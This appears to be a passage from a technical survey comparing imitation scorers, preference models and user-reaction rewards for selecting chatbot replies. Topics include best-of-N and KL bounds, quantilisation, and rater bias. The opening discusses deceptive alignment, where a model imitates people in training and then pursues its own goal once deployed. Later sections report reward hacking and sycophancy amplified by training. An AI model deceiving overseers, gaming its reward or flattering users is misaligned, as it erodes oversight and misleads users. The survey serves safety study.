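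Cohen and Hutter give the most space to deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, mainly for reinforcement learning. In the version for imitation, a goal-directed part of the network copies people during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its own goal once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter object that nothing in training would lead this part to believe that its world continues after each update. They also argue that it could not protect itself, because its only useful job during training would be to approve the output of whatever part of the network predicts people. Since "a rock could do" that, training would tend to replace it with something simpler. They admit that this last point is not decisive and may depend on the network's design.

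Their conclusion is narrower than Christiano's slogan because it concerns only threats to humanity's survival. An imitator that poses no such threat can still insult users, as Lee Luda did, or give them bad medical advice, because people do both.

### Whether pure imitation is capable enough

If imitation is safe only because it is weak, developers will soon add a stronger learning method. In a 2025 online forum exchange, one participant argued that imitation can capture what a person is like at one moment but not how they learn over weeks and months. People change as they work on a problem, whereas a trained language model's parameters stay fixed while it writes. A developer could add another learning method, but then Cohen and Hutter's argument would no longer apply. The participant gave the example of a Pac-Man player trained to imitate people who are kind to the ghosts, which will quickly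 stop being kind if it then learns to maximise its score.

The other side replied that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn too. Better algorithms might imitate people faithfully over much longer periods, for example by making better use of what the model has already written.

The participants tried to make the disagreement concrete with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They asked whether a model shown a full record of AlphaZero improving from a beginner to a grandmaster rated 2500 could continue the process to 3500 by prediction alone, with fixed parameters. Nobody ran the experiment, but the sceptic was confident that the model could not. The defender first agreed, then said that a future imitation learner could do it if it had a chess simulator and could play about as many games as AlphaZero.

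A dialogue system can be useful without making discoveries over several months. But the leading assistants already combine imitation with reinforcement learning, so a safety argument about pure imitation doesn't cover them.

### Sampling and selecting

Cohen and Hutter's safety argument for imitation depends on the system behaving like a person. Samples from a good predictor of human text meet that condition. But the argument doesn't cover even a pure imitator once a developer uses it to rank replies, because selection changes how often each reply appears. Even choosing the replies that the model rates as most likely to be written by a person can produce inhuman text. The most probable texts under GPT-2, for example, were repetitive loops that people hardly ever write.

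Best-of-N limits how far this can go. If the policy writes a particular reply with probability $p$, the reply can win only if it appears among the $N$ draws, so

$$P(\text{selected}) \le 1 - (1-p)^N \le Np.$$

Best-of-$N$ selection therefore makes any reply at most $N$ times as likely. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is dangerous and the scorer rates it above all the others. Best-of-16 sends it 0.16% of the time, best-of-1,000 sends it 9.5% of the time, and best-of-100,000 sends it almost always.

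The familiar formula for the KL divergence also comes from this process. Rank all possible replies by score and let $u$ be a reply's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If ties are negligible, an ordinary sample's position is uniform, while the best of $N$ has density $Nu^{N-1}$. The divergence is then

$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1} \ln\!\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

or 1.84 nats for $N = 16$. Many papers treated this as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound. If a policy has just two equally likely replies, the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69, however large $N$ becomes. The formula is nearly exact when the policy is unlikely to draw the same reply twice, as with long replies.

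Beirami and colleagues also prove that a best-of-N reply scores higher than a single ordinary sample at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time. This limit is 94% for 16 draws and 99.6% for 256. Going from 16 to 256 draws therefore raises the limit by less than six percentage points, but it can make a dangerous reply up to 16 times as common as it was with 16 draws.

The $N$-fold cap is a much stronger guarantee than the KL bound. A policy limited only by a KL divergence of 1.84 nats could raise the probability of the dangerous reply from one in 10,000 to about 26%, while best-of-16 could raise it to at most 0.16%.

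Unrestricted optimisation has neither limit. A policy trained only to maximise the score ends up always sending the highest-scoring reply. If that reply originally had a probability of one in a million, it becomes a million times as likely, and the policy has moved 13.8 nats from the original model. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a language model normally gives every possible text a nonzero probability. The fact that training can only amplify replies the original model could already produce therefore offers little protection.

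But a small distance doesn't guarantee a good reply. In the laptop example, always sending "Oh no, that sucks" is only 0.8 nats from the log, because people send it so often. Wahi argues more generally that a scoring error close to the starting policy can do harm even if the policy moves little. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which stronger selection lowers the true reward. Best-of-N can pass this threshold while staying within its KL bound. Meena's replies became less sensible somewhere between 20 and 400 candidates.

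Still, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that best-of-N comes close to the highest reward possible for a given KL divergence. It also shows that when the reward is faulty, results move further from the ideal as the reward's error grows or the KL penalty weakens.

### A KL limit measured from a copy

When reinforcement learning starts from a model trained to imitate people, the KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from that model rather than from the human behaviour the developer trusts.

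*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping a policy close to an imperfect imitator need not keep it close to people. Cohen and Hutter also co-wrote the defence of imitation. Training makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{human} \,\|\, \text{imitator})$ small, and the penalty keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{imitator})$ small, but neither limits $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{human})$, which must be limited for safety. Suppose people never threaten a user, but the imitator does so once in a thousand replies because its data could not rule it out. A policy identical to the imitator then has a penalty of zero, but $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{human})$ is infinite.

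Reinforcement learning can then find and amplify such replies. Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable explanation of its data, can't confidently rule out simple behaviour in situations it has never seen. In such a situation, a policy can switch to a simple strategy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The KL divergence from the imitator that this adds does not depend directly on how much training data the imitator had. More data only makes simple, unprecedented situations rarer, and does so extremely slowly.

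They tested part of this with Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text. The model continued a conversation between a teacher and a student. A copy learned to write the teacher's lines and was rewarded according to how positive the student's replies sounded. The copy's total divergence from the original model over a 256-token conversation could not exceed a fixed limit.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Starting the silence used much of the budget, but continuing it used almost none, because the original model predicted that a silent conversation would stay silent. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 chose the original model's conversations over those from the 20-nat budget 89% of the time, and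 over those from the 10-nat budget 85% of the time.

A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to turn a behavior that occurs in one of 22,000 conversations into one that occurs in every conversation. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps ignoring remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one of 22,000 real conversations, so the policy was probably further from real teachers than from the model of them. Best-of-N would have to choose from about 60,000 complete conversations before its KL bound reached 10 nats.

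The experiment shows that a policy can stay within a KL budget and still behave in a way people would not. It does not confirm the whole theory, since silence is simple, but not because it is optimal.

The proposed pessimistic imitator gives each reply the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. In the pharmacist example, one plausible model gives "yes" zero probability and the other gives "no" zero probability, so the imitator never gives either answer. It hedges 10% of the time, makes small talk 5% of the time and asks for help the other 85%. If the true model of the demonstrator is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives a reply more probability than the demonstrator does, so limiting a system's KL divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the demonstrator. But nobody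 knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model, and someone has to be available to help.

### Quantilisation

Best-of-N caps amplification as a side effect. Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper for a 2016 workshop, is designed around such a cap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, described the method in its 2015 announcement *New paper*. A quantiliser ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top share of some base distribution, such as the actions a human would be likely to take.

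For a dialogue system, let $D(y)$ be the reply predictor's probability for each reply and $s$ the share to keep. Replies in the top $s$ have their probability divided by $s$, and the rest are dropped, with an adjustment for a reply on the boundary. No reply becomes more than $1/s$ times as likely. If $c(y) \ge 0$ is some harm that the scorer ignores, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \le \sum_y \frac{D(y)}{s}\,c(y) = \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c].$$

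Choosing from the top 10% therefore causes at most 10 times the expected harm of ordinary sampling, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times. These limits hold even if the developer doesn't know what the harm is. Taylor proved that no other strategy achieves a higher score with the same guarantee.

Best-of-16 and a quantiliser that samples from the top sixteenth of replies can each raise a reply's probability by at most a factor of 16. The quantiliser gives every reply in the top sixteenth the full increase, while best-of-16 gives it only to replies at the very top and leaves some probability on poor ones. On average, best-of-16 picks a reply at the 94th percentile of the scorer's ranking, and the quantiliser picks one at the 97th.

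Imitation works better as a source of candidate replies than as a measure of their quality. In the laptop example, a 10% quantiliser that ranks replies by usefulness sends the expert's advice half the time and the rice tip the other half, for an average usefulness of 6.0, compared with 2.3 for plain sampling. If it ranks them by likelihood, it always sends "Oh no, that sucks".

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) argues that the guarantee holds only if the demonstrations are adequate and whatever the score leaves out has limited upside. If the omitted part could be very good but only moderately bad, either plain imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee.

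Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated games with deliberately flawed scores. One score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a system that maximised it leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers did better than maximisers on the true objective in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, when keeping the top 1% of demonstrations, and did somewhat worse than it in the other two, including video pinball, the only game in which the guarantee applied. Carey's quantilisers were trained to imitate the best demonstrations, so imitation errors may have weakened the results.

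A developer can easily approximate a quantiliser by drawing 160 replies and choosing at random among the 10 with the highest scores, which preserves the 16-fold cap. Training a policy to behave this way without the extra sampling is harder, and a comment in Forethought's newsletter describes it as an open problem.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. If 5% of the replies in a log are abusive and the scorer gives them high scores, a 10% quantiliser can send abuse half the time. The guarantee also weakens over a long conversation, because the cap applies separately to each message. Over ten turns, a 16-fold cap allows a particular sequence of the system's messages to become about a trillion times as likely. MIRI's announcement likewise warns that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

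## Imitation scorers compared with scorers trained on judgments

The main alternative to ranking replies by imitation is a preference model trained on human judgments. Several teams have compared the two on the same candidate replies. Preference models usually perform better, but not on every kind of task, and the judgments they learn from are also a proxy.

### Right answers and better answers

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, ran the broadest comparison, using seven of Anthropic's language models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. Their data paired a good answer with a bad one. The imitation scorer trained only on the good answers and ranked candidates by average log-probability per token. The preference model saw both answers and learned to give each a single number $r$ by minimising

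$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}}\big).$$

This loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and approaches zero as the good answer pulls ahead.

On tasks with right and wrong answers, the two scorers did about equally well. For one task, the researchers collected about 500,000 Python functions, had models write new versions and ran tests on them. Each scorer then ranked up to 100 attempts at functions it had not seen, and the two scorers' top choices were correct about equally often. The scorers also tied on Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, and on four of five sets of ethics questions, such as whether an action is morally acceptable.

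The preference model did clearly better on tasks where quality was a matter of degree. These were predicting which of two summaries people preferred, which continuation of an event was most sensible (HellaSwag), and which of two situations was more pleasant for the person in it (the fifth ethics set, on utilitarianism).

Askell and colleagues explain that when quality varies by degree, an imitator can train either on only the very best examples, which are few, or on many examples of lower quality. A preference model can learn from two poor answers as long as one is better. In the laptop example, a judgment that "Put it in rice" beats "no idea lol" teaches a preference model that some advice is better than none, while an imitator trained on the winning reply learns to recommend rice.

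The ties are weaker evidence for imitating logs than they appear, because the imitation scorer learned from answers already known to be good. The coding models had also seen a lot of Python before the experiment. Askell and colleagues suggest this is one reason their result differs from an earlier one in mathematics, where a trained checker did better but the models had only thousands of problems to learn from. The two kinds of task also overlap, since a program that passes its tests can still be well or badly written.

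In the coding experiment, some preference models' first choice was correct less often when the pool of attempts was larger, presumably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong program that scores very well. With a reliable scorer, a larger pool should make the first choice more likely to be correct.

The same paper reports a result more favourable to likelihood. The researchers wrote about 200 pairs of replies to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and ranked the replies in each pair with the mutual-information score. Larger models chose the better reply more often when the prompt began with 14 invented conversations with a polite, accurate assistant. These conversations gave the models a better speaker to imitate, without any training on judgments.

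### Agreement about summaries

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how well likelihood predicts people's choices. They trained a reward model on about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and compared it with the log-probability from a model trained to imitate human summaries. Both models have 6.7 billion parameters. The table shows how often each scorer gave the higher score to the summary that a human rater chose. Both summaries in a pair came from the same system, so a scorer could not do well just by favouring the better system.

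| Source of the summaries | Log-probability | Reward model | Choosing the longer | Another rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1.3B copying model | 61.9% | 70.8% | 54.4% | 68.6% |
| Reddit, 6.7B copying model | 54.3% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| Reddit, 6.7B preference-trained model | 47.3% | 62.3% | 55.8% | 60.4% |
| News, 6.7B copying model | 47.6% | 66.5% | 62.4% | 66.9% |

The reward model agreed with a rater about as often as another rater did, even on news articles, which it had never trained on. Log-probability was useful for the weakest writer's summaries but no better than guessing in the last two rows. This is probably because a weak writer makes more of the obvious mistakes that log-probability can detect, while a better writer's summaries differ in ways that require judgment.

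Length accounts for some of the failure. Log-probability was higher for the shorter summary in 64% to 74% of pairs, whereas raters tended to prefer the longer one. A larger imitation model did not reliably help. The 1.3-billion-parameter and 6.7-billion-parameter versions chose the same summary in roughly nine pairs in ten, so most of their errors were probably systematic.

The reward model had the opposite bias. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the shorter version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human raters preferred it 76.4% of the time. Adding "What should I do?" to the end of a summary raised a smaller reward model's score about two thirds of the time, even though the posts came from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and aren't asking for advice.

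Heavy optimisation made these faults worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier reward model with KL penalties of different strengths. Light training improved the summaries, but with more training their quality fell while the predicted scores kept rising. The scores eventually became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

The comparison also favours the model trained on judgments, because raters spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and the team could not afford to collect a similar amount of high-quality summaries to imitate. The results therefore don't show how well an imitation model would have done with better examples.

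### Votes and replies on Reddit

*Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) is the closest test on conversation logs. Gao and colleagues trained their system, DialogRPT, on 133 million pairs of Reddit comments. Separate rankers learned to predict which of two comments had more net upvotes, more direct replies, or a longer thread below it. These are looser judgments than a paid rater's because timing and visibility also affect them, so they compared only comments that answered the same message within an hour of each other.

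The rankers started from DialoGPT's parameters, so DialoGPT's likelihood is a natural baseline. The table gives accuracy on new pairs, where random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Scorer | Votes | Direct replies | Thread length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the reply | 48.8% | 51.3% | 50.8% |
| Likelihood of the context given the reply | 56.0% | 57.1% | 55.7% |
| Word averages | 57.1% | 59.6% | 58.4% |
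| Trained ranker | 68.3% | 75.2% | 69.5% |

Ordinary likelihood was useless for predicting a comment's popularity. Reverse likelihood, which underlies the mutual-information score, did slightly better, but worse than a crude method that scores each word by the average popularity of the comments containing it. Under that method, "lol" and "wow" lower a comment's score, while "anyone" and "why" tend to raise it. The trained ranker had the advantage of learning from the same kind of feedback that the test measured, so its lead shows only that likelihood does not predict popularity, which is different from usefulness.

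Gao and colleagues also trained imitation scorers, using real replies as the right answers and either random comments or DialoGPT's output as decoys. They then tested each scorer on the other scorers' tasks.

| What the scorer learned from | More votes | Real reply or random comment | Human or DialoGPT reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 68.3% | 52.6% | 66.7% |
| Random decoys | 52.2% | 84.3% | 41.3% |
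| Random and DialoGPT decoys | 52.2% | 86.4% | 88.0% |

The vote ranker could barely distinguish a real reply from a comment taken from another conversation. Every comment in its training data was a real reply to the message above it, so training did not require it to detect relevance. The imitation scorers learned to detect relevance but could hardly predict which of two real replies people would like more.

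DialogRPT therefore multiplies the two scores:

$$P(\text{preferred, human-like} \mid x) = P(\text{preferred} \mid \text{human-like}, x)\; P(\text{human-like} \mid x).$$

The first factor comes from the rankers trained on feedback, whose training data contains only human comments. The second lowers the score of a draft that doesn't look like a human comment.

Five judges compared each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies. The combined score predicted their preference 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.9% for the feedback rankers without the human-like factor and 53.9% for DialoGPT's likelihood. Using imitation as a filter thus improved the predictions a great deal. Gao and colleagues did not report how well the human-like score did alone on this test, so it is unclear how much the feedback rankers added to it.

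Multiplying the scores can also reject a good reply for being unusual. In the earlier laptop example with a policy that usually gives expert advice, the discriminator scored C, the expert's advice, at 0.06 and A, "Oh no, that sucks", at 0.90. If a preference scorer gave C 0.9 and A 0.3, the products would be about 0.05 and 0.27, and A would win. A rule that only discarded drafts with a discriminator score below 0.05 would keep both and choose C for its higher preference score.

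### Token probabilities or a separate score

A preference model can also compute its score from token probabilities. The developer trains a language model $\pi$ on preferences and defines the reward by how far each reply's probability has moved from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The more common design adds an output layer, called a head, that converts the network's internal representation of the whole reply into one number. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each pair of scorers had the same starting model, training data and loss. All the training data were preferences, so the results are evidence about the form of the score, not about imitating logs.

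| Training data | Test | Separate head | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Reworded or translated replies | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics test | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

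Razin and colleagues conclude that token-probability scorers depend more on exact wording than scorers with a head do. In a simpler experiment, they trained both kinds to score replies that agreed with a statement higher than replies that disagreed. Both were perfectly accurate on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the scorers with a head were still perfectly accurate, while the token-probability scorers were right only about 2% of the time.

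One-word replies show how this can happen. Suppose raters prefer "Yes" to "No", and training changes only the model's output weights. The difference between the two log-probabilities depends only on the logits of those two words, because the softmax denominator cancels:

$$\log \pi(\text{Yes}) - \log \pi(\text{No}) = z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}.$$

Training raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers that of "No", but doesn't change those of "Sure" and "Nope". Their rewards stay equal, so the scorer can't rank them. With longer replies, this training can even lower the reward of a paraphrase of the preferred reply, which explains accuracy below 50%. A head instead scores the representation of the reply, so if "Sure" has a representation close to that of "Yes", raising the score of one also raises the score of the other.

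Another proposed explanation was that a token-probability scorer has to learn to write good replies, which can be harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the problem of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The token-probability scorer distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the scorer with a head, but could not write any valid routes.

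Removing $\pi_0$ from the formula did not close the gap either. Without it, the score is proportional to ordinary log-probability, which likelihood-based imitation scorers also use. These scorers therefore probably have the same weakness, whatever data they learn from. But token probabilities did better on mathematics and code after training on chat. The endogenous reward's strong result on RM-Bench also came from token probabilities, in a model that had already been trained on preferences.

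### Errors in human judgment

People disagree about which replies are better. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) measured the reliability of a single rater of text at 0.241, on a scale where 1 means that raters agree perfectly. If raters' errors are independent, the reliability of an average over $k$ raters is

$$\frac{0.241\,k}{1 + 0.241\,(k - 1)},$$

or 0.49 for three raters and 0.74 for nine. This fits the paper's estimate that moderate reliability costs three times as much as a single rating and good reliability nine times as much. Extra raters do not remove a bias that they all share.

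One shared bias favours familiar text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that annotators tend to prefer replies to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. More preference data doesn't remove this bias, because a reward model that predicted the annotators' choices perfectly would reproduce it.

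If $u$ is a reply's real usefulness and $\alpha$ the strength of this bias, the learned reward is $u + \alpha \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$. The formula for the optimal policy then gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\big(u(x, y)/\beta\big).$$

Training on judgments therefore favours common replies, as training on likelihood does, but it also rewards usefulness. In the laptop example, C is seven points more useful than A but 2.2 lower in log-probability, so A would rank first only if the bias exceeded about 3.2 points of usefulness per unit of log-probability.

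Replacing human judges with language models may not remove this bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges favour text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

Raters can also reward flattery. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted people's choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

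Sharma and colleagues used the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 for best-of-N selection. The selected replies were more truthful when the model's prompt included a user explicitly asking for the truth. Without that prompt, the model sometimes selected flattering replies over more truthful ones. Stronger optimisation increased some kinds of flattery but reduced others.

More recent evidence suggests that the human bias is smaller and less uniform than this might imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often correct. They had a language model grade how strongly each reply supported the user's claims and whether those claims were valid. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, but ties were the most common result in all three datasets they studied. The gap between the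 share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable and the share in which it was less agreeable was:

- 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, where crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply
- 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of replies
- 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a project with annotators in five countries

When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, raters in Chatbot Arena favoured more agreeable replies by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment favoured less agreeable replies by 2.3 points. The preference for agreeable replies therefore depends heavily on the choice of raters and their instructions.

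A small bias in raters' judgments can grow during training. Suppose raters choose a flattering reply over an equally good honest one 55% of the time. Under the exponential-choice model, this gives flattery an extra reward of $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.2. If half of the starting policy's replies are flattering, training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the share to 88%.

This calculation assumes that flattering and honest replies are otherwise equally good. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a more general analysis by Shapira and colleagues, in which the direction of the change depends on whether the starting policy's more agreeable replies tend to receive higher rewards. How much this happens in practice is less certain. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most evidence linking preference training to increased flattery is observational and does not separate the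 effect of the reward from that of the training method.

### Matching the scorer to the candidates

Which scorer works better depends largely on how the candidates differ. Imitation works well when some candidates are garbled or off topic, or when the task has a right answer and the people being imitated are reliably correct. Scorers trained on judgments are more useful when every candidate is competent but some are better than others, as with several drafts from a good chatbot. PARED's modest gain from choosing among 16 replies from the same model fits this pattern.

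Selecting strongly for high scores is risky with either scorer. None of these comparisons tested both scorers on the same conversational replies as the pool grew, so it is unclear which would become unreliable first. A developer can correct a preference model by collecting new judgments on the replies it wrongly favours, whereas refitting a discriminator on those replies only trains it to classify them as machine-written.

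Imitation can also reduce the number of judgments a preference model needs. Askell and colleagues first trained their models on millions of pairs of texts from public websites, then on a small set of judgments. With only 500 judged pairs, the extra stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters. In the first version of this stage, both texts in a pair were written by humans, and signals such as Reddit votes determined which was better.

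Askell and colleagues also tried keeping the better Reddit comment in each pair and replacing the worse one with text from a model trained to imitate good comments. The preference model then learned to tell human writing from machine writing before it was trained on the final judgments. This prepared it much better than pairs of human comments did for HellaSwag and somewhat better for summaries, but the results on ethics questions were mixed. They suspect the method had an advantage because all of HellaSwag's wrong answers and many of the summaries were machine-written.

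## Scoring a reply by the user's reaction

A log also shows what the other person said after each reply. A developer can train a model to predict that reaction, then favour replies that are likely to get a good one. If $u$ is the user's next message and $g(u)$ rates it as a reaction, the score of a reply is

$$r(x, y) = \sum_u p(u \mid x, y)\, g(u).$$

The log contains samples from $p(u \mid x, y)$, the distribution of user reactions, so no annotation is needed to estimate it. The score doesn't reward a reply for being common, so rare but good advice can rank highest. But the developer has to choose $g$, and every choice is a new proxy. The table applies two simple choices of $g$ to the laptop replies, using invented probabilities.

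| | Reply | User writes back | User writes back happily | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Oh no, that sucks | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2 |
| B | Put it in rice | 0.65 | 0.60 | 3 |
| C | Unplug it, don't power it on… | 0.55 | 0.50 | 9 |
| D | no idea lol | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 |
| E | Same here, beer… | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1 |

Rewarding a reply whenever the user answers favours A, since sympathy invites the user to keep talking. Rewarding it only when the user's answer is happy puts B just ahead of C, because rice sounds easy and the user won't find out for a day or two that it didn't help. C still comes second, whereas it ties for last when replies are scored by likelihood.

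DialogRPT's upvotes are reactions too, but they come from onlookers. The signals below come from the person the system is talking to.

### Sentiment and laughter

For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 small chatbots online and collected 14,232 exchanges with users. They computed several rewards from these, including the sentiment of the user's messages, the number of words the user typed, the length of the conversation, and laughter, measured by counting each "ha". They also rewarded the chatbot for asking questions, which it could do regardless of what the user said.

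They then trained new chatbots only on the stored exchanges, a method called offline reinforcement learning. This keeps half-trained systems away from users, but it also means the systems can't test their reward estimates in conversation. Their algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the future reward of each possible choice and picks the choice with the highest estimate. The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. If ten choices are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.5. Trying the choice would soon correct this error, but in offline training it remains.

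Jaques and colleagues countered this with a KL penalty, which discouraged the chatbot from diverging from a model trained to predict ordinary dialogue. They also estimated each future reward several times, with random parts of the network switched off, and used the lowest estimate. Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, in garbled sentences such as "where did you say to me?" Chatbots trained with the penalty became polite and cheerful. Crowd workers rated the chatbots on five seven-point scales, and the penalised versions scored 14.0 to 14.7 in total, compared with 11.9 for plain Q-learning.

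These comparisons leave out the model that training started from. A follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), included that model. The study used 45,179 exchanges for training and 80 new raters.

| System | Total rating | Reaction score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.0 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning, no penalty | 8.7 | 0.01 |
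| Q-learning with KL penalty | 12.2 | 0.10 |
| Softer Q-learning with KL penalty | 11.3 | 0.25 |

The reaction score combines the standardised values of the rewards that depend on the user. People reacted more warmly to the penalised systems than to the starting model, but rated them lower. Ratings for diversity dropped the most. Jaques and colleagues suspect that, with so little data, the systems settled on a few kinds of reply that people had responded well to before.

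The same mismatch appeared when they trained eight chatbots on one reward each. The chatbot rewarded for its own cheerful tone drew the best user reactions but got the lowest rating, 12.1. The highest rating, 15.5, went to a chatbot rewarded for not repeating itself, a reward that doesn't measure the user's reaction. Each rating has a margin of error of about two points, so the differences among the better chatbots may be due to chance.

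### Replies that provoke an answer

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used a much larger log, with 3.1 million messages from users of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot and as many from the chatbot. They trained classifiers to predict, from the conversation and the chatbot's reply, whether the user's next message would have a particular property. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the system sent the one the classifier scored highest.

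In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons that the new reply won minus the percentage that ordinary BlenderBot won. Crowd workers judged these comparisons, and GPT-3.5 labelled the controversial and unfriendly replies. Its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

| What the classifier predicted | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot, no selection | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
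| No classifier, likeliest reply | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Any answer | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| An answer of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A positive answer of 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| A joyful answer of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting for replies that got any answer from the user did not improve quality and made replies more controversial, possibly because a provoked user is likely to write back. Selecting for long answers did best with the judges, but it also rewards replies that provoke angry rants, and more replies were unfriendly. Selecting for joy in the user's answer did nearly as well and halved the share of controversial replies.

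Only the leads for long and joyful answers were statistically significant at the 5% level. The rise in unfriendliness was also small in absolute terms, at about seven replies in 200.

Pang and colleagues also compared two of these scorers with the simplest form of imitation scoring, which is choosing the most likely reply. The long-answer scorer won 37.0% to 29.5%, and the joy scorer won 33.0% to 29.0%, with the rest ties. Learning from reactions thus helped a little. One reason the gain was small may be that reactions are hard to predict. When half of the test examples had the property being predicted, the classifiers were right between 60% and 76% of the time. The researchers couldn't train a useful scorer for how many more messages a user would send.

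Most of the signals also made BlenderBot ask more questions. The share of replies that sought information rose from 32.5% to between 41% and 60%, and some of the questions had little to do with the conversation.

Rewarding happiness has a drawback that these ratings don't measure. Pang and colleagues warn that a system that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects. A user who learns that a warranty doesn't cover spilled water will probably write back unhappily, even if the answer is correct and they need to know it.

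### Longer chats at Chai

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on the app's logs. Under their main label, a reply is engaging if the user sends at least $K$ more messages after it. The chatbot generated four replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. They had fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary conversation data made it bland.

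A reward model trained on 12 million labelled replies raised the average number of messages per conversation by 51%. The researchers then compared three labels in a 30-day test on new users. One signal was whether the user pressed a button to make the chatbot try again.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
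| The user doesn't ask for a retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative to having no reward model, and those for active users have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The label that lengthened conversations the most brought back the fewest users. Predicting retries barely changed conversation length but doubled the gain in returning users. Length was therefore a poor proxy even for the company's aim of keeping users.

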